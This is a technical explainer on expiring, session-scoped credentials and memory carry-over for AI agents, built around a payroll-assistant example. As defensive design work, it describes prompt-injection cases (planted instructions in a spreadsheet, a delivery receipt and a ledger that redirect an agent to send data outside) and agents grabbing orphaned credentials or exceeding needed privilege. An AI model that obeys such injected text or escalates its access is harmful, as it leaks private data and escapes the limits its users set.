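# Session-Scoped and Expiring Authority for AI Agents, and Controls on What Their Memory Carries Between Sessions

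## Agents, credentials, sessions and memory

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions on a person's behalf, such as reading files, querying a database or sending mail. To do this it needs authority, meaning the full set of resources it can reach and effects it can produce, which people delegate to it. A session is a run of interaction between identified participants and an agent, with a defined start and end. Session-scoped authority is granted for one session, and nobody can use it after that session ends. Its opposite is standing privilege, which exists all the time, whether or not a task needs it. Many agents also have persistent memory, which means the system stores information in one session and can supply it to the model in a later one. An agent's access can therefore expire on schedule while the information it obtained through that access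 remains stored.

We use one example throughout. A company runs a single AI assistant for all its staff. Alice, who handles payroll, wants Carol to have a summary of the month's figures. At 10 a.m., Alice gives the assistant permission for one hour to read the payroll folder and send Carol one summary.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how such a program works, using the example of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.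 For Alice's job, the first call might list the payroll folder, the next few might open the spreadsheets in it, and the last might send the mail to Carol.

A model's context is the text it receives for one call. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness resends the conversation history with each call, including earlier tool results. A salary that the assistant read at five past ten is therefore still in the context of later calls in that conversation, even if the permission to read it has since ended. The context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, limits how much history the harness can send. When a Codex conversation passes a certain length, the software compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model, which could still contain a figure after the tool result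 it came from had been removed.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional distributed systems, whose programmers settle in code which component calls which. An agent's user states a goal, and the agent selects the operations as results arrive. Different routes to the same goal use different resources. The assistant could total the salaries itself, or it could upload the spreadsheets to a hosted analysis service. Either way Carol gets a summary, but uploading the spreadsheets discloses the payroll to another company, and permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that agents with broad goals try several paths unpredictably, and that even an agent with strictly limited access may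 find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more. At ten o'clock there is no list of steps for Alice to approve, so she can only set bounds on what the assistant may do.

The loop also puts instructions and observations into the same context. Suppose one of the payroll spreadsheets contains an instruction to copy the file to an outside address. The harness appends it to the prompt along with the salaries, and the model may act on it as though Alice had written it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but the role only influences the model and does not block a tool call. Zhou and Zhang frame the requirement as one of authority, in which a retrieved document may supply facts for a report but should not gain the power to approve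 a disclosure merely by entering the context.

The same caution applies to text about permissions. Codex adds a description of its file and network access to the prompt, along with instructions on when to ask the user. The sandbox described there covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits. What an agent can do depends on the credentials it holds and on what the services it calls check.

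### How an agent gets access

The crudest way for Alice to give the assistant access is to share her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with doing this for any application. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access than it needs, and Alice can't limit how long the access lasts or which files it covers. She can revoke one application's access only by changing her password, which also locks out every other application that uses it.

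An API key is a string that a program presents to a service in place of a login. It avoids sharing the password but has several of the same faults. NIST notes that a static key does not prove identity, so anyone who obtains it can call the service, and that it gives broad access with no scope attached. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. If the assistant used a long-lived key to reach the company's file store, it could still open the payroll folder next week, along with everything else the key gives access to.

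OAuth, the usual alternative, is a protocol that lets a person give an application access to part of an account without sharing the password. The published standard is Hardt (2012). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is a draft successor that consolidates later security advice. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and Dissana (2025) describe the OAuth consent flow as the primary way to delegate authority to agents that connect to consumer services such as email.

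OAuth distinguishes four roles. In the example Alice is the resource owner, the file service is the resource server, the assistant is the client, and the company's login system is the authorization server. The usual flow has six steps:

1. The assistant requests authorization by sending Alice's browser to the authorization server.
2. Alice logs in there and consents, and the assistant receives an authorization code, a temporary credential that represents her consent.
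3. The assistant presents the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
4. The server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The assistant sends the access token to the file service with its request.
6. The file service validates the token and returns the files.

The assistant never receives Alice's password. The access token has a scope, which limits what the client may do, and a lifetime, which the authorization server sets. Hardt and colleagues want the lifetime to be short to limit the damage if a token leaks, because an ordinary token is a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use.

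OAuth leaves scope values to the authorization server or to extensions. If the company's server offers only "read files" and "send mail", Alice can't use a plain scope to limit the assistant to "this folder" or "one message, to Carol", and something else has to enforce those limits. The server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The server decides how long the refresh token lasts. Hardt and colleagues give the example of one whose expiry moves forward as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. An assistant with such a token can let its one-hour access token expire at eleven and get a new one a minute later. The grant can therefore last longer than an hour, and token expiry is only one of several time limits that can end it.

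### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under the principle of least privilege, a principal (a person, agent or service on whose behalf or in whose name an action is taken) should have only the permissions that its task requires. Alice's arrangement follows this principle by limiting the assistant to one folder, one message, one recipient and one hour. Zhou and Zhang call this a grant, a delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. To use the hosted analysis service after all, the assistant would need an approval, an explicit confirmation from a person that permits one sensitive action or enlarges the grant. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because the permissions a task requires depend on which plan the agent picks.

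Least privilege also does not prevent one kind of error. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

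The compiler had a legitimate use for the permission. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that it ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which to use for which file. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that it holds authority from one party and uses it for another. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records could not have supplied one for them.

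A shared assistant acts for Alice in one conversation and for Bob in another, and it may also have its own service account. If the software that runs its tool calls uses whichever stored token works, a request from Bob can go through on Alice's authority, even if every grant was as narrow as possible.

### Persistent memory in four steps

Credentials determine what an agent can reach, but what it can recall depends on a separate mechanism. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) explains that memory affects an agent's behaviour because software retrieves stored items into the model's input, while the model's weights stay the same. Sending the model every past conversation each time fails over long use, according to *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026), because the histories eventually exceed any context window, long prompts take a lot of compute to process, and models tend to miss facts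 in the middle of them. Systems therefore keep the history outside the model and fetch a small part of it when needed. Omri and colleagues divide this process into seven stages, four of which matter here.

To **write** a memory, the system turns an interaction into records. Some systems store the text verbatim in chunks, while others have a model extract the content. Mem0, one of the ten systems that Omri and colleagues profiled, rewrites conversation turns as short facts, then adds each fact as a new record or uses it to update or delete an existing one. A memory may therefore be a paraphrase that doesn't identify the file it came from.

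**Store.** The records go into a database, a graph, a search index or a directory of files.

**Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, the system selects only a few records that seem relevant. In one of their main tests, Omri and colleagues used histories of about 360,000 tokens (the units of text that models process, roughly word fragments) and let each system return at most ten entries per question. Relevance means a match with the question, and it doesn't depend on who may see the answer unless the designers add a filter.

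**Insert.** The software places the selected records in the context, where the model can use them like anything else in the prompt.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) condenses the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$. The function $R$ retrieves the records relevant to $x_t$ from the store $M_t$, and the model $\pi_\theta$ uses the input, these records and the current goals $g_t$ to choose an action $a_t$. The function $U$ then updates the store using its current contents, the input, the action, the feedback from the environment $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Actions affect what $U$ writes, and what it writes affects later actions, so one bad write can affect many later steps. Neither $R$ nor $U$ takes the user's identity or the current time as a separate argument,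 and much of access control for memory consists of adding them.

Designers have given this less attention than recall. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, includes access control, privacy filtering and auditability in the life cycle of a memory. But Omri and colleagues found upkeep weak or absent in many current systems, so records accumulate indefinitely with no rule for pruning them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving that state than into governing it or giving it up.

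### Four places where material stays

People use "memory" to mean several kinds of storage that behave differently after a session ends. One is the conversation transcript, which records messages and, in many systems, tool results. A later session can retrieve it through search. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets paying users prompt Claude to search their past conversations, and each search appears as a tool call.

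Memory notes are whatever the agent or its software saved. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory that persists between sessions, where Claude can create, read, update and delete files. According to an earlier beta version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude automatically checks this directory before it starts a task. A note can therefore enter a later session without anyone asking for it.

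A vector index lets software find text by meaning. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar content get similar lists. To search, it converts a question in the same way and returns the passages with the most similar lists. The index can cover transcripts, notes or documents, and often holds copies of the passages.

Workspace files are the ordinary products of the work, such as a draft summary or a temporary spreadsheet. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, not its closing message. An agent that starts its next session in the same workspace can read these files, so they can serve as memory even if nobody thinks of them that way. Deleting a note leaves the transcript, the index entry and the draft in place.

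### Bob's session the next day

Alice's session goes as she intended. The assistant reads the folder and sends Carol the summary, and its access token expires at eleven. The next morning Bob, who isn't allowed to see the payroll, opens a session with the same assistant and asks for help budgeting for two new positions. He means no harm, and the assistant has an obvious reason to look up salaries.

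By then, the transcript from the day before may still hold the spreadsheets as tool results, and the index may still hold passages from them. There may also be a draft of the summary in the workspace, a note that Alice allows payroll summaries to go to Carol, and a refresh token that nobody cancelled. Material like this, which the agent obtained under a particular grant or from a particular audience, is privileged context. Carry-over is any path by which this material, or the authority behind it, affects another session.

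Ding and colleagues explain why checking a single session is not enough. A designer can infer good behaviour from clean input and authorized tool calls if the agent resets after each task, but not if stored state can shape or authorize its next action. Their examples include a cached credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

Shared assistants with shared memory are already in use. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes one, in public beta, whose memory belongs to the channel where people talk to it rather than to any individual. Memory from public channels is available across the workspace, while each private channel has its own store. In such a system, whether Bob's budget request turns up Alice's figures would depend on where she held her conversation.

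Alice knows that one token expires at eleven o'clock, but not what the assistant can still do after that or what information it still has.

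## What it means for authority to last only for a session

At ten o'clock, Alice gave the assistant a grant with seven parts. The holder, who may use the grant, is the company's assistant. The beneficiary, on whose behalf the holder acts, is Alice. The permitted operations are reading and sending, and the resources are the payroll folder and Carol's address. The grant also has a start, an end condition and a use limit, which allows any number of reads but only one message. Authority is session-scoped when the end of the session is one of its end conditions, so nobody can use the grant afterwards, even if there is time left on it. Alice's grant ends when her session does or at eleven, whichever comes first.

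Naming the beneficiary helps prevent the confused-deputy error, and a use limit keeps the assistant from sending Carol forty messages before eleven. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list similar items for a single tool call, including the chain of principals behind it, its arguments and its session. They argue for checking them at every call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

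### Five clocks

"Session" is a loose word, and a system may have at least five periods in mind when it ends someone's access.

| Clock | What starts it | What ends it | Alice's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | Signing in | Signing out, or the login system's time limit | 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Conversation | The first message | Closing or deleting it, if anyone does | Alice can reopen it next week |
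| Task | Stating the goal | Reaching the goal or giving it up | 10:00 to 10:25, when the summary goes out |
| Approval | A person's yes | One use, a set time, or a change in the circumstances behind it | Ends when the mail to Carol goes out |
| Token lifetime | Issue of the token | The expiry time | 10:00 to 11:00 |

A server can check a token's clock by comparing two times. The task and approval clocks depend on events that another component has to detect and report, so designers may be tempted to use a different clock instead. If an assistant drops Alice's permissions when she signs out, it will fail at a job she meant to leave running, but if it keeps them for as long as the conversation exists, it may keep them indefinitely. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that agents often act long after the user's last interaction, so a request for approval can't depend on a live browser session. *When Consent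 Outlives Context* (2026), which examined eight production agents, describes the opposite problem, in which consent remains exploitable after the situation that justified it has changed.

### When the purpose ends before the token

The mail to Carol goes out at 10:25, but the token is valid until 11:00. For those 35 minutes, the assistant holds a valid credential it no longer has a reason to use, and a server that checks only the credential will accept its calls. This is authorization decay, in which a token outlasts the task it served. More generally, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a call may be permitted even when the evidence about the task behind it has gone stale.

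Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure this. Let $A_t$ be the set of permissions an agent can reach just before step $t$ of a task, and $P_t^*$ the set that this step needs. The total excess over a task of $T$ steps is

$$\text{CSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |A_t \setminus P_t^*|$$

which counts one unit for every unneeded permission at every step. Part of this excess is stale, meaning that the agent has already made its last legitimate use of the permission.

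Suppose Alice's task has three steps (reading the folder, saving a draft and sending the mail), and each needs one permission. If the assistant holds all three permissions throughout, it has two more than it needs at each step, for a total excess of 6. If it receives each permission at first use and keeps it, the excess is 0, then 1, then 2, for a total of 3. The stale part of the excess, meaning permissions kept after their step has ended, is 3 in both cases because no permission is revoked. The total falls to zero only if the assistant receives each permission when its step begins and loses it when the step ends.

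Yu and colleagues replayed 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps under four policies. Average excess was 117.33 when the agent had every permission in its domain, 26 when it had only those its task required, and 13 when it received each one on first use. The stale part of the excess was 13 under all three. Excess was zero when permissions ended after each step, but this was guaranteed by the design because the simulation used advance knowledge of when each permission would last be needed, which a deployed system would have to infer.

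In a second test, a small language model, Qwen2 7B, chose the calls for a simulated mail task that required it to read, draft, send an approved message and archive. In half the runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the approved message contained an instruction to send another one to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine of these runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where it ended with the sending step. All 24 runs completed the required sequence. With one task, one model and three runs per condition, the test is little evidence of how often agents misbehave, but it shows that ending a permission can contain an injected action without making the model any harder to fool.

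### Neighbouring terms

Session-scoped authority is defined by when it ends, whereas task-scoped authority is defined by its purpose. A task-scoped grant covers what one task requires and should end with that task. A session can contain several tasks, and a long task can run through several sessions, so neither kind of authority implies the other.

Just-in-time access controls when a permission starts, so that the system grants it when the agent needs it and not in advance. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends a similar approach of beginning with minimal scopes and requesting more as needed. That advice alone doesn't determine when the added scopes end. In the replay by Yu and colleagues, granting permissions on first use instead of at the start of the task halved the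 total excess but left the stale part unchanged.

Zero standing privilege means that an agent has no authority anywhere in the system between grants. An agent with session-scoped permission to read payroll doesn't meet this condition if it also has a permanent key to the mail server. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies usually do the opposite, and when they configure an agent they give it every tool its role might ever need.

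### OpenFGA

OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, has a model for attaching permissions to tasks. It stores each permission as a record, called a tuple, that links a subject, a relation and an object. The subject is usually a person, but in this model it is a task, which starts with no permissions. For Alice, the application would write one tuple that lets her task read the payroll folder and another that lets it send mail to Carol.

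The subject can also be every task in a session, if the user chooses "allow this for this session", or every task an agent performs across all its sessions, if the user chooses "always allow this". Conditions can make a tuple expire after a set time or cap the number of calls. OpenFGA evaluates these conditions using the current time and call count, which the application supplies with each check. The model can require that the calling agent belong to the task, so another agent can't use Alice's task to reach her files.

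This is enough to express nearly all of Alice's grant. But the application has to count the messages correctly, recognize when the task is complete, and then delete the tuples. It also has to check separately that Alice may read the folder, since a task's permissions should not exceed those of the person who granted them.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) places a program between the agent and the services, which keeps Alice's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. When the agent submits a plan, the program works out which OAuth scopes the plan requires and asks Alice for any she has not yet granted. She can refuse a scope or allow it once, for this session, or always. At the start of each session, MiniScope copies her permanent permissions into a separate record and adds what she grants during the session to that copy. It discards the copy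 when the session ends, and of the new permissions, only those she chose to "always allow" remain.

Choosing the scopes is harder than it sounds because they overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one route, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest set overall. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimization problem:

$$\min \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \text{ covers } e_i} x_v \geq 1 \text{ for every planned call } e_i$$

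Here $x_v$ is 1 if the solution includes scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a scope is based on how many methods it opens. This cost doesn't measure the damage those methods can do, though their paper allows other cost functions. *Incomparable Minima* points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the minimum-cost set is unique.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests written by a language model because real ones were not available. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the scopes. Judged against MiniScope's own solution, proprietary models found the minimal set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases and open models in 20 to 34 per cent. The solver and the permission checks added 1 to 6 per cent to running time (the paper's introduction gives 1 to 7), not counting time spent waiting for the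 user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18 to 60 per cent of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it change and delete mail, although the interface advertised only reading.

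These results support the choice of scopes more than the session limit. The evaluation did not compare permissions that ended with the session against permissions that continued, so it does not estimate how much harm ending them prevents. MiniScope also cannot restrict actions more narrowly than the scopes it works with. If Alice allows sending for the session, an injected instruction can redirect a message meant for Carol to someone else, because the altered call uses the same permission. "Allow once" would limit the assistant to one message, but that message could still go to the wrong person.

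### PAuth

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gap between a type of action and a particular action. Permission to make transfers does not specify an amount or a recipient, and the right amount may depend on something the agent has yet to look up. In the paper's system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service involved independently determines which calls the task implies.

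Sharma and colleagues give the example of a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. Chase receives the signed text, and a language model on its server translates it into a short program in a restricted language. Deterministic software then extracts the one call that concerns Chase and its conditions, which together are called a slice. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed envelope, a record that ties the value to the call that produced it. Chase can then verify the balance and compute the payment. A transfer of $300 to Citi goes through. If the agent tries to send $301, or $300 to another account, Chase asks the user.

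To test this, Sharma and colleagues assembled 100 tasks, most of them adapted from the agent-security benchmark AgentDojo, and 634 calls that deviated from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. After the researchers rewrote vague instructions as explicit ones, PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without asking the user. With the original wording, it accepted 71 and asked the user about the other 29. It also asked the user about all 634 deviating calls instead of accepting them. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and the kind of task.

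The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The tasks were mostly unambiguous, the server's model had to translate them correctly, and the test did not measure whether a user would refuse a bad request after seeing it. PAuth would suit Alice's task less well because it represents anything a language model writes with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the mail service would have to ask her to approve the summary. The services would also receive the text of her task.

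PAuth is designed to leave no permission behind after the task, but it does not enforce a session boundary. Sharma and colleagues state that it authorizes an agent rather than a particular session, and that without session isolation on the server, an agent could replay an authorized call from another session. Even a grant that specifies the exact operation therefore needs a separate control to confine it to its session.

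### Authority that only shrinks

An end time does not prevent misuse before the authority expires. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture published by Cloudflare, adds a rule that a task's authority can become narrower while the task runs but never wider. When the agent accesses protected data, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes permissions that an administrator has listed in advance. In Alice's case, if the assistant opened a payroll spreadsheet, it could lose access to the hosted analysis service but still be able to mail Carol.

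Silverlock gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts each night. It has ten minutes to fetch a report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also contact vendor support. When the report arrives, the harness withdraws the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support. It gives the model the report only after every component that enforces permissions has confirmed the change. One ledger contains planted instructions to send the account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the harness rejects the call, even though the original grant included contacting support. The summary can still go out because it has a fixed format with no free text.

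Renewing the credential doesn't restore permissions the ratchet has removed or extend the task past its maximum lifetime. A person can't restore those permissions either, so work that needs them has to start as a new task in a separate environment. Silverlock acknowledges that coarse rules will block legitimate work, and that data can still leak through an approved destination or a route outside the system's control. The architecture comes without an evaluation, so how much legitimate work the rules would block is unknown.

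### The argument for session limits

The case for ending authority with the session has four premises: agents need authority only for a time, authority they don't need is a risk, someone or something can recognise when the need has ended, and obtaining the authority again, if an agent turns out to need it, is less of a problem than the risk avoided.

Four cases test them: a payroll job that takes seventy minutes but has only a sixty-minute token, the nightly reconciliation agent, a conversation that Alice reopens a week later, and a sub-agent that keeps working after the agent that started it has stopped.

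The payroll job's need for authority is temporary, though the job takes longer than Alice expected. In the reopened conversation, the need may have ended and begun again, or Alice may now want something different. A sub-agent needs its authority only while someone still wants its result. The nightly agent is a harder case because its need recurs every night indefinitely. Silverlock treats each run as a new task with its own ten-minute grant, but the scheduler still needs a standing privilege to start the runs. That privilege is easier to defend than a standing key held by the agent, because the scheduler can only launch jobs that someone has already defined and doesn't need to read the ledgers, where an attacker might plant instructions.

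There is some direct evidence that unneeded authority is dangerous. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary more than 30 per cent of the time. Noyan makes the simpler point that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. For the nightly agent, a ten-minute grant is open for less than one per cent of the day, which greatly reduces the value of a stolen credential. The short grant doesn't protect against the planted text in the ledger, because that text reaches the agent during those ten minutes. Expiry does remove a real danger in the reopened conversation, where week-old permissions would otherwise remain alongside week-old tool results and any instructions hidden in them. The argument against unneeded authority doesn't cover the seventy-minute job, which is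 still using its authority when that authority expires. A sub-agent whose result nobody wants is a clearer case of unneeded authority, and it may keep using that authority out of the original user's sight. Silverlock adds that a permission may go unused for many runs because it covers a rare recovery path, so disuse is weak evidence that an agent can do without it.

The weakest premise is that a system can recognise when a task ends. Yu and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using workflows without branches, retries or repeated permissions. In practice, Carol may reply that a column is missing, and it isn't obvious whether fixing it is part of the same task. As the payroll job shows, a timer can also end access before the task is finished. The end of a nightly run is easier to recognise, because the run ends when the summary appears in the finance channel or the ten minutes run out. MiniScope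 uses the end of the session as a substitute for the end of the task, but a conversation that Alice can reopen has no natural end. The system has to decide whether reopening it continues the old session or starts a new one, and Alice has to ask again for payroll access only if it starts a new one.

Sub-agents add a bookkeeping problem because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes the plan. In OpenFGA's model, a sub-agent that shares the parent's task loses its permissions when the application deletes that task's tuples. A sub-agent with its own, narrower task has fewer permissions but would keep them unless the application had recorded the connection between the tasks. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has sub-agents derive their authority from a ceiling that applies to the whole task, and Silverlock places all work belonging to a run under one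 ceiling and one maximum lifetime. With either approach, the system can tie the end of both agents' authority to the task or run they share.

How disruptive renewal is depends on who does it. At eleven, the software could exchange a refresh token and finish the payroll job without bothering Alice, but if it can repeat this without limit, the one-hour token limits the software little more than a standing privilege would. Asking Alice preserves the limit but interrupts her, and the job stalls if she is at lunch. The nightly agent's run would usually fail if it had to ask a person, so its renewal has to be an automatic check against a fixed policy. Renewal is easy when Alice reopens a conversation, because she is already there to answer. A sub-agent may have nobody to ask once its parent is gone, and stopping it can waste the work it has done.

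MiniScope's confirmation rates suggest how often people might have to answer requests, and they may become less attentive as the requests become more frequent. Neither MiniScope's evaluation nor PAuth's compares those interruptions with the harm they prevent, so the fourth premise remains a judgement about each kind of task. The premise is easiest to accept for payroll, where one wrong message can expose everyone's salary and an extra question takes Alice a few seconds to answer.

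### Power and knowledge

All of these limits restrict what an agent can do. An employee whose badge has expired can't open the records room, but he still remembers what he read there. An agent's credentials and permissions are like the badge, and its memory is whatever its software has stored and can place in a later context. Zhou and Zhang likewise note that withdrawing access to a source can block future reads, but information already stored needs separate controls on its use and release.

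Measures of authority can miss information an agent has kept. Yu and colleagues count the permissions an agent can still reach after a task finishes. An assistant with none left would score zero even if its notes contained every salary in the payroll folder. The assistant could also pass those salaries on more readily than the employee, since retrieval can bring them into Bob's session without anyone deciding to tell him.

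Stored material can also restore authority. A password that the assistant copied into its notes is information, but anyone who gets the assistant to recall and use it regains the access it provides. Silverlock's architecture therefore checks restored memory before a new task receives any credentials or tools. If nobody has classified that material, the task starts with restricted permissions or does not start.

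## How expiring credentials are issued, bound and narrowed

Alice's permission limits the assistant only if the file and mail services have something to check, so the company's authorization server issues a token. To get that token, the assistant has to prove which program it is, which already requires a credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox and resolve it by separating identity from authority. One credential identifies the running program. The server issues another, with permission to act, only after it has evaluated the user, the company's policy and the requested call. The identifying credential must not also open the payroll folder, because that would make it a standing privilege.

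### The fields of Alice's token

Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed blocks of text with named fields called claims. The assistant's token for the file service could look like this, with clock times in place of the numeric timestamps that real tokens use:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "aud": "file-service",
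  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": "10:00",
  "exp": "11:00"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and `act` identifies the agent using it. The `aud` field identifies the service that should accept the token, and `iss` identifies the server that issued it. The `scope` field lists the permitted operations, and `iat` and `exp` give the times of issue and expiry. The issuing server signs the whole block, so any change invalidates the signature, but anyone who obtains a copy can read it.

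When the assistant requests a spreadsheet, the file service verifies the signature, confirms that `aud` and `scope` match the request, and compares `exp` with its own clock. From eleven o'clock it refuses the token. The service can do this without contacting the authorization server because the token contains the information it needs. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out a drawback in *Overlaying Governance*, which is that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued and can't adapt when circumstances change.

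Alice's grant had seven parts, and the token expresses some of them badly. It has fields for the holder, the beneficiary and the start time. But `files:read` could cover every file Alice can open, not only the payroll folder. The expiry time records eleven o'clock but not the end of her session, and no field limits the number of uses.

### What "send mail" leaves out

To write to Carol, the assistant needs another token, with the mail service in `aud` and `mail:send` in `scope`. Alice allowed one summary to one person, but this token allows any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang use a nearly identical case to show how a correct policy can fail. The policy system may have recorded the recipient and the content accurately, and the mail service may validate the token accurately. The restrictions disappear between the two, when the server turns the policy into a scope. Zhou and Zhang state the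 condition that a faithful translation has to meet:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

$P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effects that those credentials and rules allow. The function $\alpha$ restates those effects in the policy's terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. In the mail example, the right-hand side contains one effect, sending the approved summary to Carol. The left-hand side contains everything the assistant could send with the token, including a salary spreadsheet to a stranger, so the condition fails. Blocking all mail would satisfy the condition, but Carol would not get the summary.

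More detail can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrating agent that gives a sub-agent only part of the user's request. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user, so the service authenticates the call correctly without identifying whose task it belongs to.

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an extension to OAuth, offer a place to put the missing restrictions. Instead of a short scope such as `mail:send`, the client requests a structured description of the transaction. For Carol's summary it could contain:

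```json
{
  "type": "company-mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "carol",
  "max_messages": 1,
  "content_hash": "9f2c41..."
}
```

The hash is a short fingerprint of the summary's text that changes if any word does. The summary doesn't exist at ten o'clock, so the assistant would have to request this token after writing it. The extension supplies the structure, but the mail service has to interpret and enforce these fields. If it ignores `recipient`, the longer token is no safer than the short one.

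Surapani and colleagues conclude that the unresolved problem is turning a request made in ordinary language into something a service can enforce, more than the token format. A tool's behaviour can also change after someone has written the restrictions. If the mail tool began copying every message to an outside archive, it would disclose more data under the same name and scope. Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which list the data a tool may send, its possible recipients and the changes it may make. The system could compare these lists with the approved policy before each call, but it would miss the copying if the contract omitted the archive.

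### Exchanging a token for a sub-agent

Suppose the assistant asks a sub-agent, the totals agent, to add up the salaries in one spreadsheet. It could hand over its own token, but the file service's log would then attribute the reading to the assistant. Token exchange, which Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out as a standard (RFC 8693), lets a client trade one token for another. The request includes a subject token for the party whose authority is in use and can include an actor token for the party that will use it. In Alice's case the server could return:

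```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "totals-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "file-service",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": "10:20"
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor. Jones calls this delegation, because the totals agent keeps its own identity while representing Alice. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Alice and the service can't tell that an agent is calling. An impersonation token can still have limits on scope and time, but an investigator who found a wrong message in the log would see only Alice's name.

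*Delegation & Agent Chains*, a page of software documentation, gives two reasons to exchange tokens at each step. The next service needs a token with its own name in `aud`, and an audit log should show which agent issued a harmful call as well as which user began the session.

Exchanging a token doesn't guarantee that the new one has a narrower scope or expires sooner. Jones says a server may narrow the scope. The old token's expiry may influence the new one's, but the standard doesn't tightly link the two. If the assistant exchanged its token at 10:59 and the server issued another hour-long one, the totals agent could read payroll until 11:59. To keep Alice's limit, the server has to cap the new token's expiry at 11:00.

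A request for several services can also grant more than the client needs, because, as Jones explains, it asks for every requested scope at every target service. If the assistant requested `read` and `send` for both the file service and the mail service, it would be asking to read Alice's mail as well as her files. Separate requests avoid this. The server should also authenticate any client that asks for an exchange, since otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

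### Restrictions that a recipient cannot remove

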